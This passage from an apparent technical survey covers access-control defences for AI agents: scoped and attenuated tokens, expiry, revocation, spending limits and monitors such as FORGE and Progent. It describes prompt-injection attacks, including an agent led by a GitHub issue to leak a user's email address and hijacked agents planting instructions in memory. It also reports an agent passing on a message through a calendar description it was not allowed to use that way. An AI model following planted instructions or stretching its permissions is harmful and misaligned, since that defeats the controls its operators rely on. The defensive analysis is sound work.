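| Where it checks | Calls and page contents | Browser requests | Server process |
| Finest limit | One object | One argument value | One folder or address |
| Test | Two case studies | 12 scripted attacks, all blocked | 14 malicious servers, nine attacks blocked |
| What gets through | Misuse within a permission | Misuse of a permitted action | Misuse of a permitted folder or address |

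These systems protect different things, and a company could reasonably run more than one. AgentBound could keep the invoice agent's accounting connector from contacting anything except the accounting system, but it could not limit the payments the agent makes there.

### Whose rights the agent uses

An agent can act with its own rights, with those of the user who instructs it, or only with the rights that both hold. Which option is best depends on who can give the agent instructions.

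An agent that processes invoices overnight has no user present, so it needs its own access rights. Giving an agent its own rights becomes risky when many people can instruct it. If a personnel agent can read every salary and answers anyone in the company, a warehouse worker can ask it what the finance director earns.

If the agent acts with the user's rights, a warehouse worker can't use it to see salaries. But when the finance director asks it to match two invoices, the agent can also close accounts, because the director can.

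Taking only the rights that both hold deals with both problems. If *R*(agent) and *R*(user) are the two sets of permissions and *G* is the grant for the task, the agent may use

*R*(agent) ∩ *R*(user) ∩ *G*.

An agent's access can be limited to what both it and the user it works for are permitted to do. Under this rule, an agent that can read all invoices can read only the Leeds office's invoices when it works for a clerk restricted to those. Similarly, an agent that is not permitted to close accounts cannot close them for the finance director, even though the director can. The service must know both identities to apply the rule, which is impossible if the agent and the user share a login.

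In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy described what happens when a program mixes rights from two sources. A compiler on a commercial time-sharing computer had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler where to save debugging output, and one of them gave it the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote billing records that the user could not have overwritten directly.

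Hardy argued that the compiler could not indicate on whose behalf it was writing. It needed its own rights for the statistics and the user's rights for the debugging output, but the system checked only whether the compiler was allowed to write to the file. His remedy was *capabilities*, references to a resource that carry the right to use it. A user would give the compiler the output file together with the right to write to it, so a user without that right to the billing file could not supply it as the output file.

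The agent in the salary question makes the same mistake as the compiler. The mistake can also occur further along the chain, at a proxy server. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists the confused deputy as an attack and identifies proxy servers as a target. A proxy connects many agents to another company's service, so a request from any of them may gain the access that the service gives the proxy.

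Prompt injection creates a form of the confused deputy problem that Hardy's compiler did not face. Meng and colleagues describe an attack on OpenAI's browser agent, Operator. A user asked it to investigate a GitHub issue, which contained instructions to get the user's private email address from Hacker News and send it to an attacker. The agent was logged in as the user, who is allowed to see that address, so restricting it to rights it shares with the user would not have helped. Protection here depends on granting the agent only the access its task needs, and investigating a GitHub issue requires no access to Hacker News.

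### Passing on fewer rights

Agents often pass work to other agents or services, which then need credentials. Forwarding the original token is the easiest way to provide them but also the worst, because it gives the recipient all of the sender's access.

With *token exchange*, an OAuth extension from 2020 (RFC 8693), the agent can instead present its token to the authorization server and request another for the next service. The new token can cover less than the original, and it can identify both the user and the agent acting for them, as the intersection of their rights requires. But the server's policy determines what the new token covers, and the standard does not guarantee that it will cover less.

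*Attenuation* gives a stronger assurance, because a token can then only lose rights as it passes from one holder to the next. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues showed how to build such tokens in *Macaroons* (2014). The service that issues a macaroon has a secret key *k*. It computes a signature from the key and an identifier using HMAC, a function that is easy to compute with the key but infeasible to run backwards:

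*s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, identifier).

Anyone who holds the macaroon can add a restriction, which the design calls a *caveat*. The holder uses the old signature as the key for the new one and then discards the old one:

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, caveat 1), and *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, caveat 2).

Suppose the invoice agent has a macaroon for preparing payments and passes some of the work to a second agent. The invoice agent adds the caveats "only to the packaging supplier" and "at most £4,200", then sends the second agent the identifier, both caveats and *s*₂. The accounting system knows *k*, so it can recompute the chain, confirm that *s*₂ matches and check the payment against each caveat. If the second agent deletes the £4,200 limit, it must supply *s*₁, which it cannot work out from *s*₂. It can still add a third caveat without asking anyone.

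An agent that passes a narrower token to another agent still has the wider one, so attenuation protects against misuse by the recipient but not by the sender. A thief who copies a macaroon can use whatever rights remain in it, which is one reason to limit how long tokens last. Caveats on separate tokens also do not limit the total that several agents may spend together.

The initial scope also has to be right. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, which selects a scope based on the task's meaning and then uses macaroons to pass it on. This selection may depend on a language model. If the model picks too wide a scope, the cryptography will prevent anyone from widening it further but won't correct the initial mistake.

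### How "send this to Alice" becomes a right to send mail

A user's limit can be lost between components even when each one works correctly. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The system correctly records the permitted content and recipient in a structured policy, but then issues a credential for the mail service that gives a general right to send mail. If the agent sends the summary to Bob, the mail service checks the credential, finds it genuine and delivers the message.

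The credential no longer contains the restriction to Alice, so checking it more carefully would not help. Either the mail service must receive and enforce the restriction, or another component must check the recipient and content before the request reaches the service.

Zhou and Zhang state the general requirement as a formula. Let *P* be the policy that the user approved, and *M*(*P*) the credentials and rules that implement it. *E*(*M*(*P*)) is the set of effects that those controls allow. The function α translates these effects into the policy's own terms, and ⟦*P*⟧ is everything the policy permits. The translation is faithful if

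α(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧.

The controls must allow only actions that the user approved. In the example, ⟦*P*⟧ contains one action, sending the summary to Alice. The mail credential also allows a message to Bob, which is outside ⟦*P*⟧, so the condition fails even if the agent never writes to him. The controls don't have to allow every approved action. A system that blocked all unapproved actions and also some messages to Alice would satisfy the condition, but the agent could do less useful work.

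The formula assumes that *P* already expresses what the user wanted, which is a separate problem. α is probably the hardest part to get right, because someone has to know what each technical request does. If the agent writes to a mailing list that includes both Alice and Bob, α must resolve the list to its members, or the list will pass the check as one harmless address. When the effects are uncertain, α should include too many rather than too few. Zhou and Zhang believe that a computer can check the condition if the policy language is simple enough and the agent has no route around the controls.

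AC4A's permission functions and ceLLMate's sitemaps both attempt this kind of translation, and both rely on people to write them correctly. If a calendar's permission function reports that a call reads only January when it also reads half of February, AC4A will enforce the wrong limit and cannot detect the error.

Zhou and Zhang suggest that tools should come with *effect contracts*, which list what each operation may read, send and change, and who may receive the data. An enforcement component could check a contract against the approved policy before allowing a call. A contract that lists an effect the tool cannot produce may block permitted work, and one that omits a real effect may let an unauthorised effect through. Contracts also go out of date. If a tool starts forwarding data to an outside company, its name and arguments may stay the same, so the old permission will still match, and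 someone has to check whether the user's grant covers the new disclosure.

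## Limiting when and for how long access lasts

Unless something ends its permission, an agent allowed to prepare a payment against order 7731 tonight can still prepare one next spring, long after the company has paid for its boxes. Security staff call this *standing access*, meaning permission that remains whether or not a task needs it.

Five devices can end it. People often lump them together as "temporary access", although each ends access for a different reason:

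| Device | What ends the access | The invoice agent's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Credential expiry | A fixed time since issue | Each accounting token stops working after 15 minutes |
| Calendar window | The clock | The agent may prepare payments only between midnight and five |
| Just-in-time elevation | The end of the step that needed more access | If an invoice has no order number, the agent may search supplier emails for five minutes |
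| Access that ends with the task | An event | Permission to pay against order 7731 ends when the accounting system records the payment |
| Revocation | Somebody's decision | The duty manager can withdraw all of the agent's access at any moment |

### Expiry and calendar windows

Expiry limits how long a token lasts, but the agent's permission may be unchanged, and the agent can get another token if the rules still allow it. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends sessions of 15 to 60 minutes for agents. In *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, Artis (2026) promotes his own design, in which tokens last five minutes by default.

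A calendar window sets when the permission itself is active. Once the window closes, even a token issued one second ago grants no access.

In 2001, Bertino, Bonatti and Ferrari, in *TRBAC*, added such windows to role-based access control. One of their examples is a company whose part-time staff may work only on working days between 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. The staff keep their role all week, but they can activate it only while the system has it enabled. A periodic rule consists of two outer dates and a repeating pattern. In their notation, the invoice agent's pattern would be

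all·Days + {1}·Hours ▷ 5·Hours.

The part before the triangle gives the starting points, here the first hour of every day, and the part after it gives the length of each window. With outer dates of 1 January and 31 March, the rule would lapse at the end of the quarter unless someone extended it.

One role's window can also depend on another's. In Bertino and colleagues' hospital example, enabling the night doctor's role also enables the night nurse's, and the trainee nurses' role starts two hours after the day nurses'. A company could likewise enable the invoice agent's payment role only while a clerk is on call. Such rules can contradict each other, for instance if enabling a role triggers a rule that disables it, so the model includes a check that rejects rule sets with such loops. A security officer can override the timetable at any time, and can bar one trainee who has done something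 dangerous without affecting the others.

This model checks the time when a user activates a role. An agent that signs in at 4:59 could therefore keep working after five, unless the system also ends its session or checks the time on every request. AWS lets administrators use the current time as a condition in a policy. Joshi, Bertino and colleagues later noted that the 2001 model covers only the enabling of roles, and proposed a broader model that can also limit duration. With a duration limit, a company could let the agent work for two hours at any point in its five-hour window.

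### Extra access for one step, and access for one task

*Just-in-time elevation* gives an agent a small permanent set of permissions and adds others, such as mailbox access, only for the steps that need them. Microsoft recommends keeping the agent's identity the same and putting the time limit on the role, token or approval. The log then records all the agent's actions under one name. Whether a person must approve the elevation is a separate condition.

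Microsoft warns that temporary access becomes permanent in practice unless it ends automatically. It describes a team that gives an agent a read-only role. The workflow then grows to include fixing the problems the agent finds, and the team grants broader access than it intended because redesigning the role would take longer. AWS describes a similar habit, in which administrators widen an agent's permissions whenever it hits an access error and never narrow them again.

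Access can end with the task only if something signals that the task is over. In Artis's design, each task gets a new agent instance with its own identity. A broker issues that instance a token for the task, refuses any request above the application's ceiling, and never reuses the identity. OpenAI also wants temporary authority to expire when the task ends.

If access ends when the agent reports that it has finished, an agent following planted instructions can keep its access by never reporting. For the packaging invoice, the accounting system can signal completion instead, since it records the payment. No similar event marks the end of a task such as "find out why sales fell", so a company would have to set a fixed deadline.

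### What a fifteen-minute token limits

Suppose 100 agents each run 200 tasks a day. Each task takes two minutes, and the agent gets a new 15-minute token for each one. Every task then leaves behind a token that works for another 13 minutes:

100 × 200 × 13 minutes = 260,000 minutes ≈ 4,333 agent-hours a day.

That is the total time for which access is valid but not needed. Each agent adds about 43 hours a day, which can exceed 24 because tokens from finished tasks overlap. While an agent goes from task to task without a break, six or seven of these old tokens are still valid at any moment.

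Artis repeats the calculation with 1,000 tasks per agent and gets 21,666 hours, but only 720 two-minute tasks fit into a day. In the smaller example, five-minute tokens would reduce the 4,333 hours to 1,000, and tokens that expired when the task ended would reduce them to almost zero.

These leftover hours matter if somebody steals a token. A thief who finds a short-lived token in a log file an hour later can't use it, whereas a token that lasted a year would still open the accounting system. Artis also ties each token to a private key that the agent holds, so a copied token is useless without the key.

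A misled agent doesn't need to steal anything. It already has a valid token and can start misusing it at once. At five calls a second, it can make

5 × 60 × 15 = 4,500 calls

before a 15-minute token expires. This is a fast pace for an agent that waits for the model between calls. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured an average of 1.7 seconds between two related calls by an agent running on GPT-4o, which would allow about 530 calls in 15 minutes. An agent that runs calls in parallel or writes a script to make them can go much faster.

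Shorter-lived tokens reduce the number of calls an agent can make, but not by enough. A token that lasted as long as a two-minute task would still allow 600 calls at the faster pace of five a second. At that pace, the invoice agent could make forty payments at its £10,000 limit in eight seconds.

Expiry limits the use of a stolen credential far better than it limits a misled agent. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, argues that short-lived credentials do not stop a hijacked agent from misusing access that it legitimately has. Expiry also protects less against thieves who act quickly, because a program can use a stolen token within seconds.

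### How access outlasts its limit

Short-lived tokens often come with a *refresh token*, a credential that software can exchange for new tokens. If the agent keeps both in the same place, a thief can copy both and keep getting new tokens after the 15-minute limit. Thakker told Help Net Security that a refresh token kept there is "a long-lived secret by another name". He prefers a proxy that obtains a short-lived credential for each call and attaches it outside the agent's reach. The proxy must still check which agent sent the request and what the request would do, because a proxy that attaches credentials to everything is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

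Automatic renewal can turn short-lived tokens into standing access, even if nothing is stolen. If the harness renews a 15-minute token every 14 minutes for as long as the program runs, the agent has access the whole time. Renewal limits access only if it can fail, for example because the task has closed or the manager has withdrawn the grant.

A token can also outlast a limit that someone set elsewhere. A 15-minute token issued at 4:55 works until 5:10, ten minutes after the invoice agent's window closes, if the accounting system checks only the token. The authorization server can prevent this by using the earliest end time that applies:

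expiry = min(issue time + 15 minutes, end of window, task deadline).

Queued actions are harder to handle because they can run after the agent's access ends. If access ends at 5:00, a payment the agent scheduled at 4:50 could still go out at 9:00. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a queued message that is no longer valid because a contact has changed or someone has withdrawn approval.

The company has to decide whether the agent needs permission at 4:50, when it schedules the payment, or at nine, when the payment goes out. If it needs permission at nine, it can never schedule a daytime payment. If it needs permission only at 4:50, a manager who discovers a fraud at six cannot stop the payment by withdrawing the permission. A reasonable compromise is to accept payments that the agent scheduled inside its window, and have the accounting system check again at nine that nobody has revoked the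 permission or changed the supplier's bank details.

Some effects outlast a session even when no work is queued. In the interview with Help Net Security, Thakker warns that a hijacked agent may write an instruction into its memory, a shared configuration file or a reply template, where the next session will pick it up. Ending the session or removing its credentials doesn't delete that text, so recovery means cleaning everything the agent could write to. OpenAI similarly advises companies to expire a task's temporary authority when the task ends and to review any lasting effects.

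### When the target changes after the check

A payment can also go wrong while the permission is still valid. Suppose the accounting system confirms at 2:00 that a supplier's bank account is approved. At 2:01 someone changes the account number, and at 2:02 the payment goes to the new account. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem.

Lilienthal and Hong hand-labelled 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of test tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. Each of the 66 needed at least two tool calls. They found that in 56 of them, a later call relied on something that could have changed since an earlier one. This counts opportunities for attack, not successful attacks.

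Their attempts to fix this through the model's planning achieved little. Rewriting the users' prompts reduced the number of plans with a gap from 55 to 53, and an automatic detector caught at most a quarter of the risky sequences. Merging two calls into one operation helped more, cutting the average time between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, though a change could still occur in that time. According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), later work found that ten open-source browser agents have the same weakness, because a web page can change between an agent's plan and its action.

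Besides shortening the gap, a system can check that the target is still the same. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) presents ZTAC, a system for confining coding agents that does this. ZTAC first works out which actual object a request refers to, such as a particular file rather than just a file name, and then makes its decision about that object. When it carries out the request, it confirms that it has reached the same object and stops if it has not.

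ZTAC treats human approvals the same way. Each approval covers one request on one object, works once and expires after ten minutes. The time limit alone would not be enough, because a target can change within ten minutes. Commey learned this from an earlier version, which tied approvals only to the request as written. After someone approved a request for one file, the agent could make the same file name point to a different file.

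In Commey's own tests of the corrected system, 2 of 74 scripted attacks succeeded, and 2 more succeeded when he removed the link between approval and object. The guarantee assumes that nothing outside ZTAC changes the files while it handles a request.

For the invoice agent, the bank account is what matters, and the supplier's name is only a label for it. The accounting system can save the version number of the supplier's record when it approves a payment, then compare it with the current version in the same step that sends the money. If somebody changed the record at 2:01, the payment fails and a clerk can review it in the morning.

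### What revocation can still stop

A manager who discovers that an invoice agent is following planted instructions will not want to wait for its access token to expire. OpenAI points out that stopping the task and revoking the credential are separate jobs. Stopping the task may leave another service with a valid token, and revoking the credential does not halt work already under way.

Revocation also takes time. Artis's design lets an operator revoke one token, everything an agent holds, everything issued for a task, or a whole chain of delegation, and the revocation reaches all services in under 30 seconds. An agent making five calls a second can make 150 calls in 30 seconds. A service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will accept a revoked token until it expires, which is another reason to issue short-lived tokens. Microsoft advises companies to practise disabling an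 agent and to test revocation as they would any other feature.

What revocation achieves depends on how far the action has gone, as Zhou and Zhang explain. For a payment, the possibilities are:

| State of the payment | Effect of revoking the agent's access | What else the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Not started | Blocks the payment | Nothing, once the accounting system has the revocation |
| Submitted but pending | None by itself | The accounting system must cancel the payment |
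| Completed | None | A refund, if the payee will give one |
| Unknown | Blocks another attempt | Evidence of whether the first attempt succeeded |

When a company revokes an agent's access, it may not know whether the agent's last action went through. Suppose the agent submits a £4,200 payment to a packaging supplier at 2:14, the connection drops before a reply arrives, and the manager revokes the agent's access at 2:15. The agent cannot try again, but the supplier may already have the money. Until the accounting system's records show whether the payment went through, the company should keep a record of the request and count the £4,200 as possibly spent, because it may pay twice if it assumes the payment failed.

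Even when the agent still has permission, a retry can pay the supplier twice. The usual protection is an identifier that stays the same across attempts, so that the service can recognise and ignore a repeat. This works well for ordinary software, which resends the same request. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may respond to a timeout by changing the arguments, splitting the request or switching tools, and the new attempt may then carry a different identifier. Using the supplier's invoice number as the identifier would help, because it stays the same however the agent words its request, but not if the agent switched to a payment service that keeps separate records.

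Some services can cancel a pending request, some can detect duplicates and some can report whether a request went through. A company should find out which of these a service supports before connecting an agent to it. If the service supports none of them, the company's only dependable control is the check made before the agent submits a request.

Disclosure is harder to reverse than a payment, which can be refunded. If the personnel agent has already read the salary file, revoking its access only prevents it from reading the file again. The figures may still be in its context or in a draft, which need their own restrictions, and anyone who has already received the figures will keep them.

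### Withdrawing one delegation among several

Deciding whose access should end is harder when agents delegate work to one another. Suppose the invoice agent and a payroll agent both use a third agent to check bank details, and the company withdraws the invoice agent's right to delegate to the checking agent. A system that responds by cutting off the checking agent and everything downstream of it will also stop the payroll checks, although the payroll agent's delegation is still valid.

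A system can also revoke too little access. Suppose only the invoice agent had used the checking agent, and the checking agent had passed work to an agent at an outside firm. That outside agent should lose its access as well, but a system that can revoke access only within the company would not remove it.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define which agents should lose access. Let *G* be the network of delegations, and let reach(*G*) be all the agents that a chain of valid delegations connects to a trusted starting point. Withdrawing a delegation *e* should cut off

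reach(*G*) ∖ reach(*G* ∖ {*e*}).

These are the agents that had no chain of authority except through *e*. The checking agent isn't one of them while the payroll link remains. If the company withdraws both links at once, it must calculate the result for both together. If it calculates each withdrawal separately, it will find that no agents are cut off, because the other link still counts as being in place.

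Liu and colleagues tested the definition on 25 combinations of workflow and input, running each 20 times. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had authority from more than one source, and in 8 of those the sharing crossed organisations. The tests show that the problem arises in a common agent framework, but they don't measure how often companies will meet it. The rule also assumes that one valid delegation is enough, so a company that requires two needs another formula. A company must also apply the rule to each permission separately, or the checking agent's payroll work would preserve its access to supplier records. The paper does not address how quickly a revocation reaches other organisations.

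### Tasks that last for hours

One objection to short limits is that agents now work for many hours. An agent that spends eight hours on a backlog of invoices would need 32 consecutive 15-minute tokens, or 96 five-minute ones. If its access expired after it prepared a payment but before it marked the invoice as paid, the next night's run could pay the invoice again.

Artis lets an agent renew its token before it expires, but renewal only extends how long access lasts. The new token has the same scope or a narrower one, the system logs every renewal, and the number of renewals is limited. In MCP's step-up authorization, by contrast, scopes accumulate over a session. Software handles the renewals, so 95 of them need not interrupt anyone. To avoid leaving work half-finished, the harness can renew the token before it starts a pair of steps that belong together.

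Renewing the token avoids the interruptions, but a misled agent can renew its token as easily as a well-behaved one, so the renewal limit becomes the real time limit. If the invoice run normally takes 40 minutes, a limit of seven renewals on a 15-minute token gives the agent two hours, which leaves room for a busy night and stops a runaway agent before morning. A limit set for the longest job the company can imagine would provide little protection.

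Thakker told Help Net Security that agents on one engineer's account spent roughly $500,000 on cloud infrastructure in about 36 hours. If they spent at a steady rate, an eight-hour limit would still have allowed about $111,000 in spending. He recommends ending a session when it reaches a cap on running time or spending, and a spending cap would have been better in this case.

Renewal is also a chance to remove permissions, because most long tasks have stages. The invoice agent needs emails while it matches invoices with orders, and needs to prepare payments only afterwards. If the broker removes access to the mailbox before it adds the payment function, the agent can't open new emails once it can prepare payments. Adding the payment function widens the scope, so it has to be a separate grant, not a renewal. Instructions from emails the agent has already read may still be in its context, so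 the payments need their own limits.

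## Conditions on amounts, order of actions, purpose and approval

A conditional permission is a rule with a test attached. The agent may prepare a payment if the total is low enough, if an order exists or if a clerk has agreed. Every test needs a fact, so the important question is who supplies it and whether the agent or an attacker could alter it. A time limit takes its fact from a server's clock, which an agent can seldom change. Most other conditions have both a weak source and a strong one:

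| Condition on the payment | Source that the agent or an attacker can alter | Source that they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| At most £50,000 a night | A running total in the agent's notes | The accounting ledger |
| No outside email after reading salaries | The agent's account of what it has read | A log that the gateway keeps |
| Only for goods that somebody ordered | The description on the invoice | The order record |
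| Only with a clerk's approval | "Approved" in a forwarded email | An approval system that the clerk signs in to |

The right-hand column holds only if the agent has no permission to edit those records.

### Amounts and shared limits

Enforcing a limit on each payment requires only the amount in the request. The agent chooses that amount but gains nothing by misstating it, because the accounting system pays what the request specifies. However, the system checks each payment separately, so forty payments of £10,000 all pass a £10,000 limit.

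A cumulative limit also counts what has gone before. If *S* is the total already paid tonight, *a* the new amount and *L* the nightly limit, the test is

*S* + *a* ≤ *L*.

Under a cumulative limit of £50,000, the sixth payment of £10,000 fails. Splitting a £15,000 invoice in two doesn't get around this limit, because the halves add up to the same total. The system has to track the total per task or per account, because an agent could reset a per-session total by starting a new session.

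Delegation makes a limit on quantity harder to enforce. In a case from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to buy one item, and the agent delegates to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Both purchasing agents stay within their limits, but together they buy two items.

A shared record of purchases is necessary but not quite enough. When the first agent's request arrives, the system checks the record and finds no purchases. If a second request arrives before the system records the first purchase, the system again finds none, so both requests pass.

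The remedy is to check the limit and reserve part of it in one indivisible step, so that no other request can come in between. Let *R* be the quantity that purchases in progress have reserved. The system tests whether

*S* + *R* + *a* ≤ *L*

and, if so, adds *a* to *R* before it looks at any other request. Here *L* is 1. The first request finds 0 + 0 + 1 and reserves the item. The second finds 0 + 1 + 1 and fails. If the shop confirms that the first purchase fell through, the system can release the reservation and let the second agent try. If the outcome is unknown, the reservation has to stay.

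Another method is to divide the allowance in advance. In *Concordat* (2026), which describes software for building agents, a parent agent that delegates work transfers part of its own budget to the child. A parent allowed one purchase can therefore pass it to only one child. This avoids a shared check at the moment of purchase, but an allowance can sit unused with an agent that cannot find the item.

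Limits on amounts also depend on correct arithmetic. An early version of Concordat accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $100 could give a child −$50 and be left with $150. The same version kept running after a dollar budget had run out. The next version fixed both faults.

*Agent Contracts* (2026) points out that the number of tokens a model call uses is known only when the call ends. A monitor outside the agent can add up token use after each action and stop the run, but the last call may already have exceeded the limit. Concordat reduces the overshoot by capping the length of the next response at the number of tokens remaining. Payments are easier to limit because the request includes the amount.

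### What the agent has already read or done

Enforcing a payment limit requires a running total of the amounts spent, but other rules require a record of the agent's earlier actions, because an action can be reasonable alone and harmful after another. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) gives the example of an agent that copies the contents of a file into a chat window. Whether that is harmful depends on which file the agent opened earlier.

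The simplest precaution is to separate abilities that are dangerous together. Help Net Security reports that Rittenhouse and Johnson advise against combining access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside in a single component. An agent with all three can read an instruction planted in the untrusted content, fetch sensitive data and send it out.

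The invoice agent comes close, because it reads documents that outsiders wrote, can look up supplier records, and can send text to the payee in a payment's reference field. The company could have one component read the invoice and output only an order number and an amount, and a separate one look up the order and prepare the payment. This is good advice against data theft, but it does less against destruction, because an agent can follow a planted instruction to delete the invoice folder without access to secrets or outside contact.

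Many useful agents need all three abilities at some point in a task. A history-based rule lets an agent have them and blocks only the action that brings them together. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor called FORGE that works this way. Its rules are in Datalog, a language for querying databases, and the central one is a single line:

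Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).

FORGE denies an action if it sends something outside, carries sensitive data and has been influenced by untrusted input. An event counts as tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, and secrecy spreads in the same way. For example, if an agent reads a vendor's document, then an internal file, then tries to email an outsider, FORGE traces the email's dependencies back to both documents and blocks it.

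Code outside the model records the events, so the agent cannot leave any out. Nobody can see which parts of its context a model used, so FORGE treats each output as depending on the whole context. This assumption is safe, but it means a harmless email can fail because the agent opened a sensitive file earlier.

Rules about the order of actions use the same record. In one test, a group of agents researched drug side effects and had to get a supervisor's approval before querying the US drug regulator's database. With only prompt instructions to enforce this rule, the agents made 40 unapproved queries over 15 runs. With FORGE, they made none and still reached the correct answer in all 15 runs, though the average run took 67.3 seconds instead of 59.4.

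The results on AgentDojo, the test tasks that Lilienthal and Hong also used, show a higher price. The agent ran on GPT-4o, and in every configuration the system repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results:

| Added defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| List of tools chosen for the task | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
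| FORGE, rules on each action's origin | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| FORGE, Fides-style data labels | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

The rules in the third row check whether the user asked for an action's effect and where the action's target came from, so an agent may still act after reading untrusted text. The label rules forbid almost any consequential action once the agent has read such text, which is why they stop so much work. Even the better FORGE policy reduced ordinary task completion by 21 percentage points. For low-stakes work, a company might reasonably prefer the plain list of tools.

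Rules that depend on an agent's earlier actions can help it complete more tasks. In simulated airline customer service, FORGE raised average task success from 74.7% to 81.5%. The rules encoded the airline's policies on matters such as cancellations, and the agent could often correct its mistake when a refusal came with an explanation.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) tests a simpler kind of memory. The company lists pairs of action types that must not occur in the same session, such as reading confidential documents and sending outside email. The monitor records which types the agent has used and blocks any action that would complete a pair. Three to nine pairs were enough for each set of test tasks. Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the run, so the test did not depend on whether the attack could manipulate a model. Attacks that sent data or money out succeeded 75%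 to 100% of the time without the monitor, depending on the target, and none succeeded with it.

That result depends on a complete list of forbidden pairs. On another benchmark, removing one pair from the list raised the rate of successful data theft from zero to 39.9%. Agents can also avoid a forbidden pair by adding a step, such as reading a document, writing it to an intermediate file and sending that file to a colleague, so the monitor must also forbid some longer sequences. An attacker who spreads the steps over two sessions still gets through, because the memory resets between sessions. When several sub-agents work at once, the monitor must decide on their requests one at a time, for the same reason as with the two purchasing agents.

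### Progent: conditions on each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places conditions on the arguments of tool calls and focuses on how those conditions may change during a task. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which names a tool, allows or forbids it, and states tests on the arguments. The tests can compare numbers, look for a value in a list, check a list's length or match a text pattern.

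For the invoice agent, one rule might forbid preparing a payment above £10,000, and another might allow payments to suppliers on a list. Progent applies the forbidding rules first, so it blocks a £12,000 payment to a listed supplier. It also blocks any call that matches no rule. After blocking a call, Progent can end the run, ask the user, or send the agent a message explaining why, so that the agent can try something else.

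An organisation can add fixed rules that apply to every task and take priority. The rules for a particular task come from a language model, which reads the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. The model might propose a bad change because of something planted in an email, so Progent checks each proposal with a solver, a program that decides whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the current policy allows and *P*′ is the proposed policy, Progent applies the change automatically only if

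*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

The new policy must not allow any call that the old one would have blocked. Suppose the old policy allows payments of up to £10,000 to the packaging supplier, and the new one allows payments of up to £5,000 to any supplier. The limit is lower, but the solver will find that the new policy allows a £3,000 payment to a stationer, which the old one blocked. Progent therefore treats the change as a widening, which needs approval.

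Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. One task on the list is to send a summary of recent mail to the user's Slack account. This requires more tools, and adding them needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, Progent narrows the rule to that recipient without requiring approval. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the model tries to comply by proposing to add a tool for sending mail, the approver can refuse.

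With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, 1.0% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Progent, compared with 39.9% with no defence. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these runs, every widening of the policy was approved automatically, to represent a careless user. The results are therefore evidence for the policies that the model wrote, but provide little evidence about the solver's check. Without updates, the first policy reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every widening, no attack succeeded.

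Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. Muruaga's later figures are less favourable. When Muruaga ran Progent with hand-written policies and a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks while under attack. With no defence, the same model had completed 68.8% and 96.2% in Muruaga's own set-up. This suggests that Progent reduced task completion by about 8 or 9 percentage points, although the two sets of runs used different versions of the test software, which may explain some of the difference.

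Progent covers only tool calls, so it cannot stop an attack that works through the agent's written answer. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that planted text in a tool's result may lead the update step to relax the rules, and that the solver's check prevents this only if someone then refuses the change. Progent also checks each call separately. Forty payments of £10,000 would satisfy the invoice rules above, so the accounting system would still have to track the nightly total.

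### Purpose

None of these tests would stop the agent in OpenAI's example from renewing a document-signing subscription, because the vendor and amount are allowed and no secret leaves the company. But the agent's task does not include committing the company to a contract.

Purpose is difficult to test because it does not appear in the request. The payment form could include a field for it, but the agent would fill that in, and might honestly write that the payment keeps invoice processing running.

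A company can instead check a record as a proxy for the purpose. It might require each payment to match an order placed before the run began by someone authorized to buy. The packaging invoice has such an order, but the renewal doesn't, so it goes to a person, as OpenAI recommends for new commitments. The check is imperfect because the renewal might match last year's order for the same service if nobody closed that order.

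Muruaga's monitor includes a more general version. Whoever starts the session declares the task in advance, including the resources and types of action it involves, and the agent cannot edit the declaration. In the tests with inserted attack calls, this reduced successful deletions and similar damage from 38.6% to 4.0%, and unwanted changes to records from 90.5% to 12.1%. In 14 of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user. For example, if the task involves creating calendar events, a declaration at that level of detail also covers the attacker's event.

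The gap also exists without an attacker. In its answer to NIST's questions, Anthropic (2026) describes an agent without email access that passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. The user had allowed it to edit the calendar to manage appointments, not to send messages. A limit on the description field would prevent this, but only if someone had anticipated it.

### Why a document can inform a decision but not authorise it

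Suppose an invoice states, "Pre-approved by the finance director." The invoice is a good source for its own number and the amount the supplier wants, but it cannot establish the approval, because the supplier wrote it and has no power to approve its own payment.

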